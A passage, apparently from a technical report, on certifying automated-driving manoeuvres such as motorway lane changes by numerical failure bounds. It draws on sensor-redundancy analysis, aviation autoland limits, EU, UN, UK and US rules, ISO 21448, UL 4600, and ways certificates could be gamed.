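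The 1 per cent comes from a theorem that adds the vehicles' certificates and requires that the vehicles influence each other only weakly. Adding their risks instead would give a total above 100 per cent, because the published values imply a risk of about 1.1 per cent per vehicle. The theorem also adds the collision thresholds, which are 10 for one vehicle and 1,000 for the platoon, and a single colliding vehicle cannot bring the total close to 1,000. Strictly speaking, the 1 per cent therefore limits the probability that a large part of the platoon is colliding at once. The published values give no useful limit on the probability that at least one vehicle collides.

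### Redundant channels and shared failures

Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss the approaching car once in 10,000 lane changes, and the automated car stays in its lane if either one detects it. If the misses are independent, both channels fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, well within the perception limit. If 1 per cent of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, the result is about 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the target for the whole lane change. In general,

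P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera does).

To meet the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸, the radar may miss at most 3 in 10,000 of the cars that the camera misses. Showing this takes about 10,000 camera misses with no radar miss among them, and collecting that many takes about 100 million lane changes. Testing the pair as a single system would take just as many lane changes. Redundancy therefore saves test driving only if engineers can provoke camera misses on purpose or have good reasons to believe that the channels fail independently.

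Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on such reasons. They want at most one safety-critical perception error in a billion hours and propose three subsystems with different technologies that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Any two subsystems may fail together up to c times as often as independent ones would. If each misses a danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most

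6cp²,

because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. For a target of 10⁻⁹, they conclude that each subsystem needs about 10⁵ test examples instead of 10⁹.

This works if c is close to 1. But if 1 per cent of failures are shared, c is 0.01/p, which is 100 at p = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 at p = 10⁻⁵. At p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target. Making every subsystem ten times less likely to fail would reduce the bound tenfold, not a hundredfold.

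They base their case for independence on physics. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around irrelevant metal objects, while the camera has the opposite weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners (lidar), but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that don't exist, so errors of the same kind should rarely coincide. Mobileye now describes two subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar, and multiplies their separate probabilities of missing an object to get the combined probability. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, validation can then take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

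Different sensors do not help, though, if both channels learned from recordings with the same gap, such as a lack of motorcyclists pulling out from behind cars. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a developer who multiplies the two probabilities has to address it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a fallback perception path that uses no AI and so cannot inherit a gap in training data, although bad weather could still affect both paths. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that a safety channel with its own model of the surroundings misses errors when that model is wrong at the same time. Comparing different channels can also stop the car unnecessarily, because they often disagree about unimportant details.

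Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind the approval of BMW's "eyes-off" system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they calculate a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Establishing that figure by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, so the assumption reduces the testing needed about a hundredfold. Without it, 1,000 encounters in which no two sensors missed the same pedestrian would only show that joint misses occur in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases.

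Werling and colleagues therefore explicitly model shared causes such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. They include even a weak influence if it affects several channels. To see why, suppose half of each channel's misses in the lane-change example occur on rainy nights, which make up 1 per cent of lane changes. Each channel then misses one car in 200 on those nights. Even if the channels fail independently in any given weather, they miss the same car with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 25 times the simple product. If the car never changes lanes on rainy nights, that probability falls below 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the remaining lane changes.

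Finding shared causes requires tests that vary several conditions together. Another example from Werling and colleagues uses simulated data. The effect of the other vehicle's angle on detection distance did not show up in 100 experiments that changed one condition at a time, but it did in 96 experiments that covered all combinations of four conditions.

### Hazards, perception and safety monitors

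Popov and colleagues, from Intel and City, University of London, model a car driving non-stop for more than a year. The car alternates between normal conditions and road hazards. Its perception system may recognise a hazard immediately, detect it late, miss it or report one that doesn't exist. Safety monitors then respond, and an accident can follow even if the perception system recognised the hazard.

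The estimate of hazard frequency comes from the highD motorway recordings. A situation counted as hazardous if the time to collision, given certain assumptions about braking and acceleration, was under five seconds. At speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, a hazard arose about every 18 seconds, or 1.8 million times in 9,100 hours.

| Failure | Probability per hazard | Probability of an accident in 9,100 hours |
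|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks the hazard | 10⁻⁴ | almost 2% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
| Monitors fail to prevent an accident, although perception was correct | 10⁻⁶ | over 80% |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | almost 100% |

Popov concludes that unreliable monitors have the largest effect on safety. At a monitor failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hazard, 1.8 million hazards give 1.8 expected accidents. But the ranking also depends on the values chosen for the model. In the model, about one overlooked hazard in 10,000 leads to an accident, so overlooking one hazard in 10,000 adds an accident probability of only about 10⁻⁸ per hazard. If one overlooked hazard in 100 led to an accident, perception errors would add as much risk as a monitor failure rate of 10⁻⁶.

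False alarms made almost no difference in the model, and neither did the time a hazard stayed overlooked, which averaged 0.8 to 3.2 seconds. The time had little effect because the model is built so that the probability of an accident does not depend on it. On a real motorway, however, a three-second delay could use up most of the gap. Popov's later version distinguishes eight driving states by location, speed and whether the vehicle is braking, and shows that the effect of a given perception failure rate on safety depends on the state.

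### From a component to the whole vehicle

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, derive a requirement for one component from the target for the whole vehicle. Their deliberately simple example is a car that drives at constant speed and has to brake for stationary obstacles:

expected collisions = P(hitting an obstacle) × expected number of obstacles.

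If the target is one collision in 10 million kilometres and the car meets one obstacle every 1,000 kilometres, it can hit at most one obstacle in 10,000. On a road with twice as many obstacles, the limit falls to one in 20,000, but the developer can reuse the perception tests if the obstacles and conditions are similar.

Where the data do not justify an assumption, Vaicenavicius and colleagues choose a pessimistic one, so that the vehicle is guaranteed to meet its target if the component meets its requirement. To show that a car is unsafe, they choose optimistic assumptions instead. For example, a car travelling at 90 km/h with 25 metres to spare has one second to detect an obstacle, which gives it ten chances if it takes ten measurements a second. If each measurement fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all ten would fail for one obstacle in ten billion, but a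 system that keeps repeating its first error would miss one in ten. Without evidence about repeated errors, the developer has to assume one in ten.

The example is not meant to be realistic. False alarms are harmless in it because nobody is driving behind the car, whereas on a motorway, braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist could cause a crash.

### The safety case and its weakest term

A safety case sets out the whole argument so that others can check it. In the layout Popov describes, the top claim is that the vehicle is safe enough in its operational design domain. An argument shows why this follows from narrower claims, which are supported by evidence such as tests, road data or model results. A separate case justifies trust in the models.

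For the lane change, the top claim is a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷ with 95 per cent confidence. The argument consists of the proof and the union bound, and the four terms are the narrower claims. Each claim should include its limit, confidence, conditions and software version. A reviewer can then change one assumption at a time and recalculate the sum.

| Term | Assumption | Alternative | New sum |
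|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Monitor misses 1 in 5,000 departures from the domain | 1 in 500 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Perception | Radar misses 3 in 10,000 of the cars the camera misses | 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other drivers | 3 in 1,000 violations lead to a failure | 3 in 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Checker and hardware | Self-test every ten minutes | Every hour | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

All four alternatives push the bound above the target, but the one for the perception term raises it most, even though that term's original limit is no larger than the one for other drivers. The weakest term is the one that could plausibly be furthest above its stated limit. Here that is the perception term, so the reviewer should first ask for evidence on failures shared by the camera and radar. About 300 camera misses in which the radar did not also miss, or three million lane changes, would be enough to rule out the alternative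 of 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence. Ciuffo and colleagues likewise suggest that an authority use the residual risk of each scenario to decide where the manufacturer needs more safety measures.

Changing the numbers does not reveal a missing claim, but a reviewer can look for one by taking known failures and checking which term would have counted them. For example, a car could drive past a stopped school bus even if all four terms were correct, because the safety condition doesn't mention school buses.

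## What an approval authority could certify

Aviation authorities certify a failure bound for one manoeuvre, automatic landing. They limit the probability of each kind of bad touchdown and accept simulation as evidence if real landings confirm the results. Road authorities mostly ask manufacturers to argue that a vehicle's overall risk is acceptable, and seldom set a numerical limit. A certificate for motorway lane changes could follow the aviation model, but it would need an agreed description of how other drivers behave.

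### The limits for automatic landing

An aeroplane that lands itself follows radio signals down to the runway. In Europe it has to meet *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), a specification from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The table shows the acceptable probabilities per landing.

| Failure at touchdown | Average | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
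| Too far along the runway (823 m for the average, 914 m for the worst case) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

These are failures in the same sense as forced braking on the motorway. A touchdown 59 metres past the start of the runway breaks the limit even if nobody notices. By the union bound, an aeroplane that just meets all five average limits breaks at least one of them in at most about four landings per million, 41 times the target for the lane change. The bank-angle limit in the last row equals that target.

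The first column is an average bound, because all variables follow their expected distributions. For the second, the manufacturer holds one variable, such as the aeroplane's weight, at its most adverse value and lets the others vary. (For wind, EASA instead adjusts the average figure using the cumulative probability of the reported wind.) The second column is therefore partly situation-specific. It covers a flight with the most adverse loading, but not one where the loading and the landing signal are both at their worst.

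The planner from the first section, whose failure rate differs by day, by night and in rain, shows what the second column adds. On average it fails 0.88 times in ten million lane changes, which meets the target of one. A second limit, ten times looser, would allow ten failures per ten million with one condition at its worst. A fifth of the planner's lane changes in rain happen at night, so its failure rate in rain is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 per ten million, and the authority would refuse to certify it for rain. In darkness the rate is only about 3. No limit applies to rainy nights alone, when the rate is 40 per ten million, so the planner exceeds the second limit only because those nights raise its overall rate in rain.

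EASA also allows the limits in the looser column as the criterion for a single runway whose altitude, slope and signal quality are known. A road authority could do the same for a difficult junction or slip road, where an average over all roads is not very informative.

### The evidence for a landing

The manufacturer's analysis has to cover at least the aircraft's configuration (such as flap setting), centre of gravity, weight, wind, landing signal characteristics and system tolerances. EASA publishes acceptable models of wind, turbulence and landing signals. Manufacturers simulate landings under these models and estimate how often each limit is broken. Mumm and colleagues used subset simulation for this kind of problem.

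Test pilots then typically fly about 100 landings to check the simulator. Even if all 100 succeed, they support a failure bound of only about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a bound of 10⁻⁶ by flying alone would take three million landings without a failure. The evidence about rare failures therefore comes from the simulator and its wind model.

EASA limits how far manufacturers can extrapolate from their test flights. Test flights should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If winds that strong don't occur during the test programme, four landings at 80 per cent of the limit or more can be enough if they match the simulator well and leave adequate margins. For airports at high altitude, test landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, but landings at 9,000 feet can support approval only up to 10,000 feet. EASA gives no credit for simulation at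 11,000 feet or above. Where the system does not perform well enough, the manufacturer has to enter a restriction in the flight manual.

Several features of landing make this possible. Engineers have measured wind for decades, and it does not change in response to the aeroplane's plan. Air traffic controllers keep other aircraft off the runway. Pilots can usually abandon the approach and try again. Most bad touchdowns are extreme versions of ordinary ones, so a simulator that reproduces ordinary landings accurately has a reasonable chance of getting the rare bad ones right.

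On a motorway, the driver behind takes the place of the wind. That driver's behaviour has no agreed probability distribution and depends on what the automated car does. The list of relevant variables is also open-ended, and can include spray, worn markings and hidden motorcyclists. A hundred test lane changes would check how well the simulator models the car's steering and brakes, but would reveal little about how often drivers accelerate to close a gap.

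An authority could still publish a standard traffic model, much as EASA publishes wind models. The model would be wrong in places, but every manufacturer would face the same errors, so their results would be comparable. The authority could correct the model as recordings accumulated. The main danger is that developers would tune their planners to the model. Learned planners already do much better on the benchmarks they were developed on than on others, so an authority would need some test traffic that applicants had never seen.

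### European rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a predefined route between two hubs, or park themselves. It would cover a driverless lorry that uses the motorway between two depots, whereas an ordinary car with a motorway autopilot falls under UN Regulation 157. The Commission's regulation contains two kinds of requirement.

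One requirement is that the vehicle be free of "unreasonable risk", defined as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and files them with evidence of compliance. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, objected to this when the regulation was a draft. It wanted authorities to set acceptable safety levels so that manufacturers would not set them for their own vehicles. The objection is a good one because a manufacturer's choices can change the limit per lane change by a factor of a hundred.

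The other kind of requirement sets fixed conditions for particular manoeuvres, such as the reaction time and braking limit for turns into traffic that has priority. These conditions are deterministic, so if they are taken literally, even one bad turn in a billion would be a violation, and no test could rule out a failure that rare.

The European rules therefore address risk without tying it to a manoeuvre, and the conditions they set on manoeuvres do not include a permitted failure rate. A failure bound per manoeuvre would combine the two by defining failure as a breach of the fixed condition and limiting its probability to p.

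The European Commission's 2026 amendment takes a small step in this direction for automated parking. Fully automated vehicles have so far been limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the amendment adds the technical requirements needed to lift that limit for cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that crosses or blocks their path. The tests include encounters with the smallest object the system can detect, placed behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing.

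Parking is the driving task most similar to automatic landing. The vehicle is slow, the place is known in advance, and stopping is nearly always safe. An authority that wanted to try per-manoeuvre certification could sensibly start with parking, by adding a permitted failure rate to the criteria it already has to set.

### UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum, known as WP.29, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. They must also fit a data recorder,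 show that their test tools, including simulators, are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

Neither set of rules appears to contain a numerical limit on failures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found only qualitative requirements for driving, such as that it "shall not cause a collision". This is because the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March (meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The final changes to Regulation 185, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them, filled in missing numbers and references and adjusted the rules on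 fallback and data recording, but did not add a risk limit.

Regulation 185 is still a draft, according to a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It will take effect six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. The global regulation has no such date, because it binds a country only once the government writes it into national law. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to adopt Regulation 185 into its own approval system soon after the vote, and Japan and South Korea to follow.

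Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to interpret and apply the requirement to match a competent and careful driver, but they have to explain their choice. They may use a model of a reference driver, a comparison of behaviour or several approaches together, and no approach is presumed to be better. A manufacturer could therefore already include a failure bound per lane change, compared with the human rate, in its safety case. But it doesn't have to, and two manufacturers that did could define a failure differently.

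In-service monitoring could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study of safety indicators that the European Commission presented to the drafting group in October 2026. The study tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, using recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

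The indicator is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but far too crude for counting rare failures. Suppose a threshold caught 80 per cent of failures and flagged 20 per cent of normal lane changes. At the target rate of one failure in ten million, it would flag about 2.5 million harmless lane changes for every failure it found. A certificate would need a log that records whether the safety condition itself was met.

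The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed looking at end-to-end systems. It is concerned that outsiders cannot see how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident. A model that is opaque and hard to reproduce also makes a failure bound harder to support.

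### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark to the UN rules. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposed in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that manufacturers submit a safety case report to the regulator. This would let manufacturers choose their own methods of assurance.

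In an earlier British proposal, *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) gave the authority a more active role. They recommended that it repeat a random selection of the developer's checks and audit how the developer ensures quality. Conventional approval tests one vehicle as representative of its type. That works for brakes, but one wrong character in the software can cause a catastrophic failure, so they also wanted a process for showing that each update had made nothing worse. Random checks are particularly useful for a failure bound, because the applicant cannot know in advance which of its logs the authority will examine.

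In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard for automated driving is in force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that take part in the global agreement are expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of a new regulation, or to notify the forum if they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment, and will take comments until at least July 2027. For now, it can act on a dangerous manoeuvre mainly after it happens, through investigations and recalls like those of Waymo and Avride.

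Federal law requires American safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. A numerical bound per manoeuvre would meet that requirement better in theory. However, an inspector who can repeat a braking test in an afternoon cannot repeat 30 million lane changes to check the bound.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two industry standards connect these legal requirements to daily engineering. The first, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise an overturned lorry. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to find as many unknown hazardous scenarios as they reasonably can, reduce the risk of the known ones, and show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. They turn that criterion into a validation target, such as a number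 of hours of driving without a certain kind of error. A developer who follows ISO 21448 can use a failure bound per lane change as such a target, counting lane changes instead of hours.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and lists many topics that the case must address or explicitly rule out. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the case's claims still hold after deployment. It does not prescribe an acceptable failure rate. Together, the two standards call for most of the material that a certificate would need, but they leave the choice of p to the developer or the regulator.

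### The contents of a certificate

The table shows what a certificate for the motorway lane change might contain. The figures are illustrative and come from the examples in earlier sections.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | A lane change, from the first sideways movement until the car has settled in a lane; every attempt counts, including aborted ones |
| Failure | A path that would force another driver, reacting after 1.5 seconds, to brake harder than 3 m/s² |
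| Domain | Motorways at up to 130 km/h, day or night, dry or rain, with the assumed share of each |
| Limit p | 10⁻⁷ on average and 10⁻⁶ with any one condition at its worst |
| Confidence | 95 per cent (δ = 0.05), with the number of earlier attempts to pass |
| Assumptions | Radar overstates the gap by at most 13 metres; other drivers exceed their limits in at most one lane change in 100,000 |
| Monitors | A second sensor for the gap; fleet and roadside recordings for other drivers |
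| Software | Version of the network, the controller and the checker |
| Completion | Share of requested lane changes that the car completes |
| Withdrawal | Too many failures, a broken assumption, or an unassessed software change |

Some of these entries have precedents. Under the EU regulation, approved software already has an identification number, although the manufacturer defines it. A certificate would have to specify that retraining the network changes the number. For the completion entry, the precedent is a method EASA accepts for landing systems that guide the pilot through a head-up display. It consists of 80 simulated approaches at the wind limit, of which the pilot may abandon no more than 20 per cent.

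The authority should calculate the threshold for suspending a certificate in advance. A planner exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per lane change has three failures on average in 30 million lane changes. If the authority suspends the certificate at eight or more failures, that planner has a 1.2 per cent chance of suspension in each block of 30 million. A planner three times worse than the limit has a 68 per cent chance, and one ten times worse is almost certain to be suspended.

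A fleet of 10,000 cars driving without pause, at the human rate of 22 lane changes an hour, would complete a block in less than six days. The 1,500 vehicles that the EU's small-series limit allows in a year would need 38 days if they drove constantly on motorways. Monitoring can therefore expose a bad planner quickly when the fleet is large, but a pilot project with 100 cars would need more than a year and a half to complete one block.

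Monitoring the assumptions gives an earlier warning. If other drivers exceed the assumed limits in one lane change in 100,000, the 10,000 cars would record about 30 violations in their first 14 hours. A doubling to 60 would be noticeable, probably before it had caused an extra failure. With the previous section's figures, the doubling would raise the bound from 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

### The case for certifying manoeuvres

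Certifying each manoeuvre separately lets an authority act more precisely than approving the whole vehicle. The authority could allow lane changes in dry weather but withhold permission for rain until the manufacturer had more evidence. If lane-change failures rose after an update, it could suspend lane changes and still let the cars drive within a lane. Under a single approval, it may have to choose between tolerating the fault and stopping the fleet.

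A failure rate per manoeuvre would also expose weaknesses that a crash rate per mile can miss, such as Waymo's failures to stop for school buses. A common definition of failure would let authorities compare manufacturers. At present, one manufacturer may count deaths per hour and another collisions per trip, and both can satisfy the European rules. If all manufacturers had to report lane changes that forced braking above 3 m/s², the authority could see whose vehicles did this least often, even if it never set a limit. This comparison may be the most practical benefit, since counting these lane changes requires a good log but no proof that the rate is below 10⁻⁷.

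### False precision and gaming

A number like 10⁻⁷ looks more certain than the reasoning behind it. In the previous section, changing one assumption about failures shared by the camera and radar raised the bound elevenfold. Someone who reads only the certificate would not know that the bound depended on that assumption. Printing the most influential assumptions next to p, each with the bound that follows if it is wrong, would show readers how uncertain the number is, but would make it harder to use.

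A 95 per cent confidence level means that an unfit planner has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that 95 per cent of certified planners are fit, because that share also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose 100 planners apply. Ten have a failure probability one-tenth of the limit, so each has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30 million lane changes without a failure. The other 90 are just above the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance. About seven fit planners and four or five unfit ones would pass, so more than a third of the certified planners would be unfit.

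If each attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of passing an unfit version, a manufacturer that submits a slightly different unfit version each time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. To prevent this, the authority could require manufacturers to register every attempt before collecting data, and make the test stricter each time. If it allowed a 2.5 per cent risk of error for the first attempt, 1.25 per cent for the second and half as much for each one after that, the total risk could never exceed 5 per cent. The first attempt would then require 37 million failure-free lane changes and the second 44 million.

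California requires developers to report how often a human takes over from a test vehicle (a disengagement), and some people treat miles per disengagement as a measure of safety. Koopman and colleagues call such figures potentially harmful, because they discourage safety drivers from intervening and encourage testing on unrepresentative roads. A lane-change certificate would create similar incentives. A developer could have its planner make thousands of unnecessary lane changes on empty roads, or fail to log borderline failures. Requiring a fixed share of the lane changes to come from each driving condition would counter the first problem.

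For the second, the authority could stage unsafe lane changes on a test track and check whether the log records them. If the log records all 59 staged failures, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of such failures. Allowing for the failures it might still miss raises the number of lane changes needed only from 30 million to about 32 million. The staged failures would have to resemble real ones, and a car that detected the test track could defeat the check.

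Certificates could also draw attention away from whatever they leave out. A car could hold valid certificates for lane changes, turns and merges and still handle a flooded road badly. This is a good reason to keep the safety case, which has to cover all driving, and to use certificates as evidence within it. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes the new UN rules as technology-neutral, and regulators might worry that fixed numbers would favour one design. In aviation, EASA publishes its probabilities but lets applicants justify different values or use other methods, which suggests that rules can include numbers and remain technology-neutral.

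Learned planners are harder to certify because developers retrain their networks often, whereas an aeroplane's landing system may stay the same for years. The authority could reduce the work by certifying the checker instead of the planner, but the manufacturer would still have to show, for every new network, that the checker catches a high enough share of its unsafe paths.
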